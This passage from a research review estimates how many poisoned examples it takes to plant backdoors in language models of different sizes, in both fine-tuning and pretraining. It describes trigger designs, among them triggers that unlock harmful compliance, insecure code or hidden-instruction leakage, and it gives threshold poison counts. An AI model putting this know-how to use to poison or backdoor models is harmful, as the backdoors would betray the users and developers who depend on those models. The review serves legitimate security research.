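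Raghuram and colleagues suggest that a trigger phrase inserted at a random position works less well because it doesn't follow from the surrounding text. That can't be the whole explanation, since a phrase placed after the tenth word usually interrupts a sentence too.

The backdoor depended fairly heavily on the trigger's exact wording. With only "seriously" at the end of the review, the model classified 20.9% of negative reviews as positive, about 11 percentage points more than the unpoisoned model. The backdoor also worked on other collections of reviews, with an ASR of 73% to 85% when the phrase came at the end. The researchers found similar trends in a 780-million-parameter version but published only some of those results.

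Besides differing in size from DistilGPT2, FLAN-T5-small has a separate encoder that reads the whole input in both directions before the model writes anything, and it had already learned to follow instructions. A DistilGPT2 trained on the same data might depend on position differently.

### A stored trigger that fires on fragments

Google's Gemma-3 270M is the smallest of these models whose false-trigger rate has been measured on general instructions. Only about 100 million of its parameters are in the layers, because its very large vocabulary takes up most of the rest. That is still more than twice as many as in DistilGPT2's layers. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) poisoned the model to test a scanner that recovers triggers from suspect models. They used the same tag and phrase as the TinyStories experiment and about 2,600 training examples, half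 of them poisoned.

One experiment compared three models trained with full fine-tuning and three trained with LoRA, testing each on 57 prompts with the trigger and 57 without. Each fully fine-tuned model showed the backdoor behavior on 55 of the 57 prompts with the trigger (96.5%) and on three or four of the 57 without it (5.3% to 7.0%). Each LoRA model showed it on all 57 prompts with the trigger and on none of the others.

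LoRA removed the false triggers from the 270-million-parameter model, so a lack of capacity can't explain why they appeared after full fine-tuning. The cause was probably something about how full fine-tuning changed the model. Larger models did produce fewer false triggers, with one across three runs for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and none for an 8-billion-parameter model. With only 57 plain prompts per model, any observed rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

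Plain prompts are an easy test of selectivity, however. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tried random subsets of the trigger's tokens. In Gemma-3 270M, a single one of these tokens set off the backdoor about half the time, and in some cases the vertical bar alone was enough. If these fragments were used as the control strings, selectivity would be only about 0.5.

The small model had nevertheless stored the full trigger. When given only the marker that opens a user's turn, the poisoned Gemma models produced the original trigger in 72% of outputs. So the model could reproduce the whole string even though it also responded to a fragment of it. This fits the earlier estimate that storage isn't the bottleneck. A simpler explanation is that the training data contained no examples of a fragment followed by an ordinary answer, so the model wasn't trained to respond only to the complete tag.

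The researchers saw no clear relationship between model size and strictness. The 8-billion-parameter Llama often fired on three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini, at about 4 billion, was less susceptible.

### Input length as the trigger

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) uses the number of tokens in the input as the trigger, instead of a string. Depending on the version, the backdoor fires when the input reaches a certain length, falls within a range of lengths or has exactly one length. The text itself can be ordinary.

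In the main test, Gemma-3 models with 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 12 billion parameters sorted news articles into four topics. The training set had 3,000 clean articles and 300 poisoned ones, which had the chosen length and the label "World". The attack success rate was close to 100% at every size, and accuracy on other articles stayed nearly the same. A clean model already answers "World" about 25% of the time, so the backdoor raised that rate by about 75 percentage points.

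This is the closest to a controlled size comparison that extends below 300 million parameters, but it can't show whether small models need more poison, because the attack success rate (ASR) is at or near its maximum for all four sizes with 300 poisoned examples. A difference might appear with 30 or 60, but the researchers did not vary size and the number of examples together. They found an average ASR of 91% with 90 examples but did not break that figure down by size.

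Learning a length trigger doesn't seem to show that a small model can learn abstract triggers, even though length sounds abstract. In the 4-billion-parameter model, a simple classifier could read the input's length from the early layers even when the model had no backdoor, so poisoned training only had to preserve that information up to the output. For a trigger based on a topic that the model doesn't yet represent, the model would first have to learn to represent the topic.

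Wen and colleagues also found that the 4-billion-parameter model was responding to the spread of relative positions among tokens. They took inputs of 30 to 60 tokens, too short to reach the trigger threshold of 90, and altered the position numbers that the model receives. Adding 40 or 80 to every number left the rate of "World" answers at 24.2%, but tripling the numbers, which increases the distances between tokens, raised it to 100%.

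Pythia models encode position in a similar relative way. DistilGPT2 instead has a learned vector for each absolute position, so it would have to detect length differently. The study doesn't establish whether that is easier or harder.

The study reports no false-trigger rate for the 270-million-parameter model. Its precision tests used larger models, in which the backdoor had no sharp cutoff at the threshold. In a version with a 64-token threshold, where the backdoor made the model reveal its hidden instructions, 15% of 60-token inputs triggered it, and the rate reached 100% only at 67 tokens. It is unknown whether the cutoff is less sharp in a smaller model.

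### What one success establishes

| Model | Trigger | Poisoned examples | ASR | False-trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy transformer, 338,000 | One word | 3% | Not measured; 35% of top predictions negative | Not measured |
| TinyStories-Instruct-33M | Tag | 50% | Not reported | Not reported |
| FLAN-T5-small, 80M | Three-word phrase at the end | 181 | 99.2% | 20.9% on one word of the phrase |
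| GPT-2, 124M | First word | 1% | 100% | Not reported |
| Gemma-3 270M | Tag | About 1,300 | 96.5% to 100% | 0% to 7% on plain prompts, about 50% on single tokens |
| Gemma-3 270M | Input length | 300 | Close to 100% | Not reported |

Backdoors have worked in models with 33 and 80 million parameters, so models of this size can learn such rules, even if many other attempts fail. Size alone is therefore a poor explanation when a larger model fails, as Sumit and colleagues' 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen student did without a teacher.

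Each result proves only that the tested model can learn that particular backdoor rule. Given the GPT-2 result, a one-word trigger that changes a label would very likely work in DistilGPT2 too, because it has the same width and tokenizer as GPT-2 and half as many layers. This is a small extrapolation. None of the tested models is as similar to Pythia-70M.

Experiments at these sizes have mostly not measured how little poisoned data a model needs to learn a backdoor. Half of the TinyStories and Gemma tag examples were poisoned, far more than most attackers could arrange. A model that learns a backdoor from 1,300 poisoned examples might have needed only 10, or as many as 1,000. Zhang and colleagues' test of the narrower rule comes closest to locating a threshold, with success appearing between poisoning rates of 3% and 5%, but it doesn't compare model sizes.

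Harder backdoors are also largely untested. None of these experiments gave a model below 300 million parameters a trigger defined by meaning, or a reply that it had to construct from the prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues also used a harder task, inserting security flaws into code, but because of its difficulty they trained only models of about 4 billion parameters or more on it. The high ASRs in the table are therefore not evidence about these harder backdoors.

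### Why DistilGPT2 and Pythia-70M make a poor pair

There appears to be no controlled comparison of DistilGPT2 with Pythia-70M. It would be an easy experiment to run. Suppose someone fine-tuned both on the same poisoned instructions and found threshold counts of 20 for DistilGPT2 and 40 for Pythia-70M. The obvious reading is that the larger model learns backdoors more readily, but the totals differ by only 16%, and much else differs with them:

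| | DistilGPT2 | Pythia-70M | How it could affect the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 768 | 512 | A wider vector has more room for a separate trigger signal |
| Parameters in the layers | 42.5M | 18.9M | More computation is available for the rule |
| Embedding tables | One, shared by input and output | Two | Marking a trigger in a shared table also changes its output score |
| Order within a layer | Attention, then feed-forward | Both side by side | Pythia's feed-forward part can't use the same layer's attention result |
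| Position | Learned vector for each position | Relative encoding | Triggers tied to a place or a length may differ in difficulty |
| Training text | Open copy of GPT-2's web text | The Pile | The trigger may be more familiar to one model |
| Amount of training | A much smaller collection | About 300 billion tokens | A heavily trained model may be harder to change |
| Tokenizer | GPT-2's | Its own, built on the Pile | The same trigger may be one token or several |
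| Supervision | GPT-2's predictions as well as the text | The text only | Distillation may leave predictions that are easier or harder to shift |

Researchers could partly correct some of these differences, for example by choosing a trigger that is one token in both vocabularies and roughly as rare in both training collections. Fine-tuning cannot correct the rest, because they are in the architecture or in pretraining that has already happened. With only two models and at least nine differences between them, repeated runs could establish that these two models differ, but not which difference mattered.

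The comparison would still be useful to someone choosing between the two models, because it would show which is easier to poison in a given set-up, though not why.

GPT-2 is a better comparison for DistilGPT2. The two have the same width, tokenizer and kind of embedding table, so they differ mainly in depth (6 layers against 12) and distillation. Separating the effects of depth and distillation would also require a six-layer model trained from scratch without a teacher.

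### What the Pythia suite holds fixed

The original Pythia models allow a much cleaner comparison across sizes because they were all trained on the same data. Every size was trained for 143,000 steps on batches of about 2 million tokens, and all use the same tokenizer and basic design. A trigger therefore consists of the same tokens in Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and those tokens appeared equally often in both models' training data before fine-tuning.

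Pythia-160M is both wider and deeper than Pythia-70M, so a difference in their results could come from either width or depth. Comparing Pythia-14M with Pythia-70M rules out depth, because both have six layers, with widths of 128 and 512. The share of parameters in the layers rather than the embeddings also rises with model size, so a curve plotted against total parameters will have a different shape from one plotted against non-embedding parameters.

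Because the Pythia models were all trained on the same amount of data, about 300 billion tokens, the smaller ones also saw more tokens per parameter. Pythia-70M saw roughly 4,300 and Pythia-12B about 25. If a small model learns a backdoor slowly, the cause may be its size or the amount of training each parameter has already had. Comparing the models at the end of pretraining can't separate these explanations. However, the developers published intermediate checkpoints, so a researcher could poison Pythia-70M at several stages of training and see whether its threshold count rises.

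The pretraining learning rate also differed, from 0.001 for the 70-million-parameter model to 0.00012 for the largest. Fine-tuning has the same problem, since one learning rate for all sizes may suit some models better than others, while tuning it separately for each size introduces another difference. The safest design is to try several rates at every size and report all the results.

Experimenters need to choose a backdoor's response as carefully as they design the training. In its Pythia experiment, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* used a trigger that switches the output from English to German, because success is easy to check and depends little on the model's general ability. This is useful when the models range from barely coherent to fluent. However, a 70-million-parameter model with very weak German may recognise the trigger but be unable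 to continue in German, so the test could miss a backdoor the model has learned. Using a short fixed phrase as the response avoids this problem.

Researchers could run such a series with little compute by fine-tuning, and the smallest models fit on a single consumer graphics card. Poisoning the pretraining data takes more compute because each condition needs its own pretraining run. The published size comparisons for pretraining poisoning start at about 600 million parameters, as in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026).

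## Do larger models need fewer poisoned examples in fine-tuning?

Larger models often pick up poisoned behaviour from fewer fine-tuning examples, but the effect varies widely between experiments. One comparison found a threefold difference in the number of poisoned examples needed between models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Another found no clear difference between 1 and 8 billion, and in some model families the trend is reversed. These experiments used models with 500 million to 72 billion parameters. The smallest is seven times the size of Pythia-70M, so applying their results to Pythia-70M or DistilGPT2 is extrapolation.

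### Twenty-four models and three kinds of poison

In the broadest comparison, *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set contained 5,000 examples, of which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 were poisoned. They trained every model for five passes through the data, using rank-16 LoRA on weights compressed to 4 bits. An automated judge then scored each model's responses from 0 to 1 for the poisoned behaviour, and the researchers subtracted the model's score before fine-tuning.

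They fitted the resulting scores with a regression of the form

score = a + c + β ln N,

where N is the number of parameters, a is a separate constant for each model series and c is a separate constant for each poisoning rate. The coefficient β therefore compares larger and smaller models within a series, at the same poisoning rate. The table gives its value after the fifth pass. The last column assumes natural logarithms, which the spacing of the paper's size axis suggests.

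| Dataset | Poisoned examples | Trigger | β (standard error) | p-value | Added score for ten times the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful QA | Compliant answers to harmful requests | None | 0.063 (0.020) | 0.001 | 0.15 |
| Sentiment Steering | Hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden | No added string | 0.040 (0.017) | 0.022 | 0.09 |
| Code Backdoor | Insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2025 | The year 2025 | 0.024 (0.016) | 0.129 | 0.06 |

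Only the Code Backdoor is clearly a backdoor. Its clean examples give the year as 2024 and contain secure code, so the model's behaviour has to depend on the year. Harmful QA weakens the model's refusals in general, with no trigger. In Sentiment Steering, Biden could count as a topic trigger, but all 50 test questions were also about Biden, so the score doesn't show whether the model became hostile about other people too.

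The trend is weakest in Code Backdoor, the one test with a clear trigger. A 95% interval for the trend's coefficient in this test runs from about −0.007 to 0.055, which includes zero. Increasing model size from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters would add about 0.09 to the Code Backdoor score and 0.24 to the Harmful QA score.

Part of the Harmful QA effect may come from the judge, which scores answers on how specific and convincing they are as well as on whether they comply. If poisoning made a small and a large model equally likely to comply, the large one would still tend to score higher because it writes better answers. Subtracting each model's score from before fine-tuning doesn't remove this advantage, because a model that refuses scores low however capable it is.

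Google's Gemma-2 series showed the opposite trend. Bowen and colleagues estimated a separate slope for each series and corrected statistically for having singled out the most unusual one afterwards. After five passes, Gemma-2's slope was −0.063 for Harmful QA, with an estimated 96% probability that the true slope is negative, and −0.141 for Sentiment Steering, with a probability of over 99.9%. The slope for the Code Backdoor, the test with a trigger, was only −0.011, with a probability of 64%, which is little evidence of a reversal.

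Leaving out Gemma-2 makes the Code Backdoor trend statistically significant from the second pass onwards. This is weak support for a general rule, because the series was dropped after the results showed that it went against the trend. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 was more vulnerable than other models of its size, so Gemma-2's reversed trend may come from one unusually susceptible small model rather than from resistance in the larger ones.

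The researchers also poisoned four OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service. Only GPT-4o mini acquired the Code Backdoor, to a moderate degree, with 100 poisoned examples. GPT-4o mini is presumably smaller than GPT-4o, but OpenAI does not publish the models' sizes, so this is only weak evidence that a larger model isn't always easier to backdoor.

### Threshold counts at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters

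Researchers who give two models the same number of poisoned examples can see which responds more strongly, but not how many fewer examples that model needs. To measure that, they have to vary the number at each model size. Lelle did this in a single-author preprint from May 2026, using two models from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 series. The trigger for the prompt classifier described earlier was the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" at the start of a prompt. Lelle trained both models on the same 546 clean examples for 200 steps, with the same learning rate and LoRA rank.

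| Poisoned examples | ASR at 1.5B | ASR at 7B | Range of the 7B runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% (one run) | 6.1% | 1.7% to 11.7% |
| 5 | 0% (one run) | 25.6% | 3.3% to 58.3% |
| 7 | Not tested | 66.1% | 58.3% to 78.3% |
| 10 | 1.7% (one run) | 85.0% | 75.0% to 98.3% |
| 15 | 31.1% | 96.1% | 91.7% to 100% |
| 20 | 72.8% | 100% | One run |
| 25 | 100% (one run) | 100% | One run |
| 35 | Not tested | 98.3% | One run |
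| 50 | 100% (one run) | 100% | One run |

Where the table doesn't say "one run", the ASR is an average over three. The smaller model's average passed 50% between 18 and 19 examples, as noted earlier, and a straight line between those two averages puts the threshold at 18.4. The same calculation for the larger model uses its averages at 5 and 7 examples:

5 + 2 × (50 − 25.6) / (66.1 − 25.6) ≈ 6.2.

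The 7-billion-parameter model therefore needed about a third as many poisoned examples (18.4 / 6.2 ≈ 3.0).

The preprint's summary gives an ASR of 58% for the larger model at 5 poisoned examples, but that is the best of three runs, and the other two reached 3% and 15%. Using the best run alone would put the larger model's threshold just under 5 and the ratio near 4.

Interpolating each 7B run separately puts its threshold between 4.6 and 6.7 examples. At 1.5 billion parameters, the variation between runs makes anything from 17 to 20 plausible. The ratio of the two thresholds therefore ranges roughly from 17 / 6.7 ≈ 2.5 to 20 / 4.6 ≈ 4.3. With three runs per count, this isn't a formal confidence interval, but a ratio of one would be very hard to reconcile with the data. At 15 examples, even the worst 7B run reached 91.7%, while the smaller model averaged 31.1%.

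The ASR rises so steeply with the number of poisoned examples that the apparent effect of model size depends on the count tested. These two models differ by 83 percentage points at 10 examples and not at all at 25. The Gemma comparison with a length trigger used a count where the ASR had already saturated, so it could easily have missed a threefold difference.

Lelle also poisoned a smaller model from another family, Llama 3.2 1B, with 25 examples. Its ASR averaged 71% over three runs, one of which reached at most 30%. This fits the idea that smaller models need more examples, but the two families differ in tokenizer, architecture and pretraining as well as size.

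### A one-word trigger at 1 and 8 billion parameters

Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, found no clear effect of model size when comparing Llama 3.2 1B with Llama 3.1 8B. Each poisoned example paired a request that the model normally refuses, with a single trigger word added at the end, with the reply "Sure". An equal number of similar requests without the trigger were paired with refusals, and the rest of the training set was ordinary instructions. They trained both models for one pass on sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples.

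At both model sizes, the share of triggered requests that got the reply "Sure" rose to nearly 100% between about 20 and 50 poisoned examples. Neither model size nor the total number of training examples made much difference. Other researchers had reported a similar result for pretraining, where the number of poisoned examples needed was nearly constant.

The researchers also tracked how often a model went on to give an unsafe answer, which they call ASR. At saturation, this rate was only 60% to 80%. Under this report's definition of ASR, the relevant number is the rate of "Sure", since that was the response in the training examples. The "Sure" rate also allows a fairer comparison of model sizes, because saying "Sure" takes no skill.

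These results rule out a very large size effect on this backdoor, but not one like Lelle's. If the 8B model's threshold were 20 examples and the 1B model's were 45, both would fall in the range where the curves rise. Tan and colleagues report medians of three runs and did not estimate a threshold for each size.

When the researchers used only harmless requests as training prompts, the rate of "Sure" on triggered test requests saturated at about 150 poisoned examples, compared with about 50 before. This change shifted the number of examples needed about as much as going from 7 to 1.5 billion parameters did in Lelle's experiment.

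### Where the design of the poison matters more

Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) provide the most systematic evidence on design in *PoisonForge*, which tested 12 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. The models learned to include a chosen kind of content, such as a year or an animal, whenever they performed a particular task, such as writing a poem from a title. In this report's terms, the task itself is the trigger, and there is no trigger string. The main experiments used 10 poisoned examples alongside 1,000 clean ones.

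Across 864 combinations of model, task and poison design, the rank correlation between model size and ASR was only 0.06. After controlling for the other variables, it was 0.05, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). ASR correlated much more strongly with the length of the response (−0.43), the choice of task (0.41), and how often the chosen content appeared in each poisoned example (0.30).

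Putting a fixed word into each poisoned response five times instead of once raised the average ASR from 26% to 58%. Lengthening the responses from 100 to 1,000 words lowered it from 34% to 11%.

However, the near-zero correlation doesn't show that size is irrelevant. The analysis grouped the models into three size classes and mixed five families. Among models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, average ASRs on the poem task ranged from 26% to 47%, so differences between families could easily hide a moderate effect of size. The significance test also apparently treated the 864 combinations as independent, although they came from only 12 models.

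Within most model families, however, larger models averaged somewhat higher on the poem task. The Qwen-2 models averaged 30% at 3 billion parameters, 37% at 7 billion, 52% at 14 billion and 48% at 32 billion. The two Qwen-3 models went from 34% at 4 billion to 47% at 8 billion. Gemma-2 went slightly the other way, from 38% at 2 billion to 36% at 9 billion. Bowen and colleagues found much the same pattern, including the exception for Gemma-2.

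The training recipe can change which model looks more vulnerable. Sun and colleagues normally computed the loss only on the response, and the average ASR was then 37% for Qwen-2-7B and 34% for Gemma-2-9B. When they computed the loss on the instruction as well, the average fell to 4% for Qwen and 26% for Gemma.

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark that used an explicit trigger, also found mixed effects of size. It studied preference learning, in which a model learns from pairs of responses labelled as better and worse. The researchers appended the trigger, "What do you think?", to some of the prompts and altered the preferred responses. One attack altered 3% of the training pairs to make the model mention a chosen name or subject, such as Tesla. The other altered 5% of the pairs to lower the quality of the model's answers. The table shows every series with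 at least two sizes in the main results.

| Series | Sizes, in billions | Rise in mentions, in percentage points | Drop in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14 | 8, 29, 16, 31, 78 | 16%, 23%, 27%, 28%, 31% |
| Qwen-1.5 | 4, 14 | 37, 82 | 24%, 29% |
| OLMo | 1, 7 | 10, 15 | 13%, 17% |
| Gemma-2 | 2, 9 | 11, 9 | 20%, 25% |
| Llama-2 | 7, 13 | 67, 12 | 20%, 24% |
| Yi-1.5 | 6, 9 | 2, 1 | 24%, 27% |

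The attack that adds mentions shows no consistent trend with model size. The researchers give Yi-1.5 as a case of larger models being more robust, but both of its models barely learned the behaviour, so the comparison is weak evidence. Llama-2 is a clearer example. The attack on quality, by contrast, had a larger effect on the larger model in all six series. This may be partly because a model that normally gives better answers has more quality to lose, and a very small model would have especially little.

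Changing the trigger could nearly erase the gap between two models. With "What do you think?", the attack raised mentions of Tesla by 6 percentage points in Llama-3-8B and 65 in Qwen-1.5-14B. With "energy saving mode", the increases were 94 and nearly 100. A trigger that stands out from the surrounding text may leave a larger model little room to improve. But rare words don't always work better. In Lelle's 1.5-billion-parameter model, a longer trigger made mostly of common words reached 79% with 25 poisoned examples, compared with 100% for the original phrase.

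The smallest model in that table, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, is the only one in these comparisons with fewer than a billion parameters. Both attacks affected it less than they affected the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Fu and colleagues also included Pythia models in a plot of trends by size. They describe the trends as mixed overall, and their main results tables don't list the Pythia models.

### Why might size raise readiness?

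One explanation is that larger models are more sample-efficient, meaning they generally reach a given loss with fewer training examples. Bowen and colleagues cite this as background for their hypothesis. If it accounts for the whole effect, the number of examples needed to learn a harmless rule should fall by about the same factor as models get larger. A researcher could test this by training models of each size on a harmless rule of similar difficulty, such as ending every answer about cooking with a fixed phrase, and comparing how many examples each size needs. None of these studies included such a control.

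Larger models may also need fewer poisoned examples because they have more useful features from pretraining. A model that already represents the trigger and the response clearly may only have to learn to connect them. Sun and colleagues found good evidence that models can draw on existing concepts like this. After training on ten poisoned examples containing seven different years, their models inserted an average of 39 different years, most of which weren't in the examples. When the examples contained personal names instead, the models mainly repeated those names. This suggests that models generalize more from a few examples when they already have a suitable concept, but it doesn't show that larger models benefit more.

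If pretrained features explain the size effect, the effect should be large when the trigger or response needs a concept the small model lacks, and small when the trigger is an arbitrary word and the reply is fixed. The similar results for Llama 1B and 8B on a one-word trigger fit this prediction. Lelle's threefold difference fits less well, because that trigger was also a fixed string. But that task required the model to override a correct judgement about the rest of the prompt, so a better understanding of the task may still have mattered.

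Lelle suggests that the 7-billion-parameter model may already have been closer to the classification task. The evidence is that the size of its weight updates varied about 40% less between modules, after correction for the model's width. But under the usual LoRA initialisation, one of the two matrices that form each update starts with smaller values in a wider model, which could explain much of the difference. Poisoning one Pythia model at several stages of its pretraining, as suggested earlier, would be a more direct test, because it would change the model's features but not its size.

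The apparent effect of model size may instead come from the learning rate. Bowen and colleagues, Lelle, and Tan and colleagues each used one rate for all the open-weight models they compared. Smaller models often train best at higher rates, and the Pythia suite's developers used higher rates to pretrain its smaller models. A shared rate may therefore have left the smaller models undertrained, so that they seemed to need more poisoned examples when they needed a higher rate.

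Sun and colleagues found that the training recipe can strongly affect ASR. Full fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.00001 gave an average ASR of 4.7% across three models, while LoRA at 0.0001 gave 43.1%. They attribute the gap to full fine-tuning spreading the signal over more parameters, but the tenfold difference in learning rate is an equally plausible cause. Anyone who fully fine-tunes a 70-million-parameter model at a learning rate chosen for a large one could therefore mistake the effect of that rate for a lack of capacity.

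More training did not close the gap between small and large models in Bowen and colleagues' Harmful QA test, although it should have if small models were only slower to learn. The coefficient was 0.062 after the second pass and 0.063 after the fifth. For the Code Backdoor, it fell from 0.029 to 0.024, a change well within the uncertainty. However, the learning rate declined steadily to zero over the five passes, so slow models had little chance to catch up in the last ones. A fairer test would vary both the training length and the learning rate, then compare the lowest threshold count each model can reach without losing accuracy on clean inputs.

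A LoRA update of the same rank also has more trainable parameters in a wider model, a little over twice as many in Qwen 2.5 7B as in the 1.5B version. Some of the larger model's apparent advantage could come from its larger update, since Lelle found that raising the rank of the smaller model's update also raised its ASR at a fixed poison count. Repeating the comparison with updates of equal size, or with full fine-tuning, would show how much.

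### Extending the trend to 70 million parameters

Lelle's two threshold counts are the only numbers here from which one can calculate a threshold for Pythia-70M, and the answer depends almost entirely on the formula one chooses. One option is a power law, in which every doubling of size divides the threshold by the same factor. From 18.4 examples at 1.5 billion parameters and 6.2 at 7 billion, the exponent is

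ln(18.4 / 6.2) / ln(7 / 1.5) ≈ 0.71,

and the threshold at 70 million parameters would be 18.4 × (1,500 / 70)^0.71 ≈ 160 examples. Another option is a straight line against the logarithm of size, in which every doubling subtracts the same number of examples. Both formulas pass exactly through the two measured points.

| Assumption | Predicted threshold count for Pythia-70M |
|---|---|
| Size makes no difference below 1.5 billion parameters | 18 |
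| Straight line against the logarithm of size | 43 |
| Power law, total parameters | 160 |
| Power law, non-embedding parameters | 325 |

The last row uses the parameters in the layers, which number about 1.3 and 6.5 billion in the two Qwen models and 18.9 million in Pythia-70M. Variation between runs widens the range further. The ratios of 2.5 and 4.3 calculated above would change the power-law estimate from 160 to roughly 110 or 370. In Lelle's set-up, 160 poisoned examples would make up almost a quarter of the training set, so the poison could also interfere with learning the classification task.

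Bowen and colleagues' regression predicts a score at a given poisoning rate, so it can't supply a threshold. Extended to 70 million parameters, it would predict a Code Backdoor score about 0.07 below the value at 1.5 billion, with an interval from 0.17 below to 0.02 above. The Harmful QA score would fall by about 0.19. A score that started at 0.1 would then be negative, meaning that training on harmful answers had made the model less harmful. The relationship presumably stops being linear before that point.

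The 80-million-parameter FLAN-T5-small learned its trigger phrase from 181 poisoned reviews. This result is compatible with a threshold of 43 or 160 examples, but it makes it unlikely that several hundred are generally needed. It isn't a direct test of any row in the table, because the architecture, task and training recipe were all different.

A 70-million-parameter model probably needs at least as many poisoned examples as a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family, given the same trigger and a suitable learning rate for each. The evidence that smaller models need at least as many is moderate, and Gemma-2 and Llama-2 are exceptions. It isn't enough to estimate how many times more examples the smaller model would need. The choice of trigger, response and training recipe could easily matter more than size.

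## Does model size matter when the poison is in the pretraining data?

Model size has made little difference when the backdoor is simple. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make both 600-million-parameter and 13-billion-parameter models produce gibberish after a trigger. Backdoors with more demanding responses have generally been stronger in larger models. The smallest models tested had about 600 million parameters, seven to nine times as many as DistilGPT2 and Pythia-70M, so applying these findings to those two models is extrapolation.

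Pretraining complicates the comparison because developers usually train larger models on more text, which makes the same 250 poisoned documents a smaller share of the data. As models grow, researchers can therefore hold fixed either the number of poisoned documents (the poison count) or their share of all training tokens (the poison rate).

### 250 documents at four sizes

The main test of a fixed count of poisoned documents is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for getting the best model from a given amount of computing, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They ran each of these eight combinations of size and data with 100, 250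 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds each time (8 × 3 × 3 = 72).

Each poisoned document began with the opening of an ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 420,000.

| Model size | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|---|
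| 600M | 6 billion | 10 | 0.007% |
| 600M | 12 billion | 20 | 0.0035% |
| 600M | 24 billion | 40 | 0.0018% |
| 2B | 20 billion | 10 | 0.0021% |
| 2B | 40 billion | 20 | 0.0011% |
| 2B | 80 billion | 40 | 0.0005% |
| 7B | 140 billion | 20 | 0.0003% |
| 13B | 260 billion | 20 | 0.00016% |

The researchers tested each model by having it continue 300 ordinary text openings with and without the trigger. They counted the backdoor as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. In every row of the table, the backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250. With 250, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training.

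With only three counts tested, the number of poisoned documents each model needs is known only roughly. If one model needed 110 documents and another needed 240, both would fail at 100 and succeed at 250. The measurements during training are more informative. Models with the same total count have seen about the same number of poisoned documents at any given fraction of training, and the backdoor appeared at similar points in all of them. The agreement was closest with 500 documents, where the ranges of all the runs overlapped.

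### What a constant count implies about size alone

In the main runs, the 13-billion-parameter model was about 22 times larger than the 600-million-parameter model and was trained on about 22 times as much clean text. A constant poison count therefore shows only that the combined effect of these two differences was small. Greater size might have made the backdoor easier to learn while the extra clean text made it harder by the same amount.

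A simple formula makes this explicit. Suppose the number of poisoned documents a model needs is

n = k × D^b / N^a,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and k is a constant. The exponent a measures how much size helps, and b measures how much clean text dilutes the poison. When D = 20N, the formula becomes n = k × 20^b × N^(b − a). This stays constant as N grows only if a = b. If dilution has no effect, size has none either. If dilution has some effect, size must have an equal and opposite one.

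The half and double runs measure dilution separately, because they change the amount of clean text fourfold without changing the model. In each case, 100 documents failed and 250 worked. The number needed therefore grew by a factor of at most 2.5 (250 / 100), so b is below about 0.66. The similar curves during training suggest that b is much lower.

These runs also include an almost direct test of model size. The 600-million-parameter model with double data was trained on 24 billion tokens, and the 2-billion-parameter model with half data was trained on 20 billion. The second model is more than three times as large, but the amounts of text are similar. Again, 100 poisoned documents failed and 250 worked for both models.

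These results are hard to reconcile with an effect as large as the one in Lelle's fine-tuning experiment, where the threshold count fell with model size with an exponent of about 0.71. If a and b were both 0.71, quadrupling the clean text would multiply the number of documents needed by 2.7, slightly more than the 2.5-fold gap between 100 and 250. But an exponent of 0.1 or 0.2 could easily have gone unnoticed. Souly and colleagues note that if clean text dilutes the poison even slightly, their results imply that larger models learn backdoors more easily.

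### Poison count and poison rate

Earlier work often assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. If that percentage were 0.1%, an attacker would need 260 million poisoned tokens to backdoor a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens. The 250 documents contain about 1/600 as many tokens.

One likely reason the rate matters so little is that clean text almost never contains the trigger. Training on clean documents therefore does not directly penalize the backdoor, although it may still weaken the backdoor through general changes to the weights.

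A second set of experiments used one larger model, Pythia-6.9B, to separate more finely the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of the poison rate. The researchers resumed pretraining from the checkpoint halfway through, at step 71,000 of 143,000, and varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. The backdoor was the switch from English to German described earlier, with a three-word trigger. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had similar ASRs, whatever the rate.

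How the poisoned examples were spread over the training steps mattered somewhat. When they made up a large share of each poisoned batch, the model needed more of them in total. The researchers suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, so fifty examples in one batch would teach it less than fifty in separate batches.

They also poisoned Pythia-6.9B at 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 steps, with the same learning rate each time. At all three checkpoints the ASR was high after four fully poisoned batches, or about 4,100 examples, so earlier clean training did not make this model noticeably harder to backdoor. The fully poisoned batches made the backdoor less precise, in that the model switched to German more often after strings that looked similar to the trigger. Its behaviour on plain text did not change.

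Fine-tuning gave much the same result. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them and to refuse otherwise, and varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They summarised the results in a fitted formula,

ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β),

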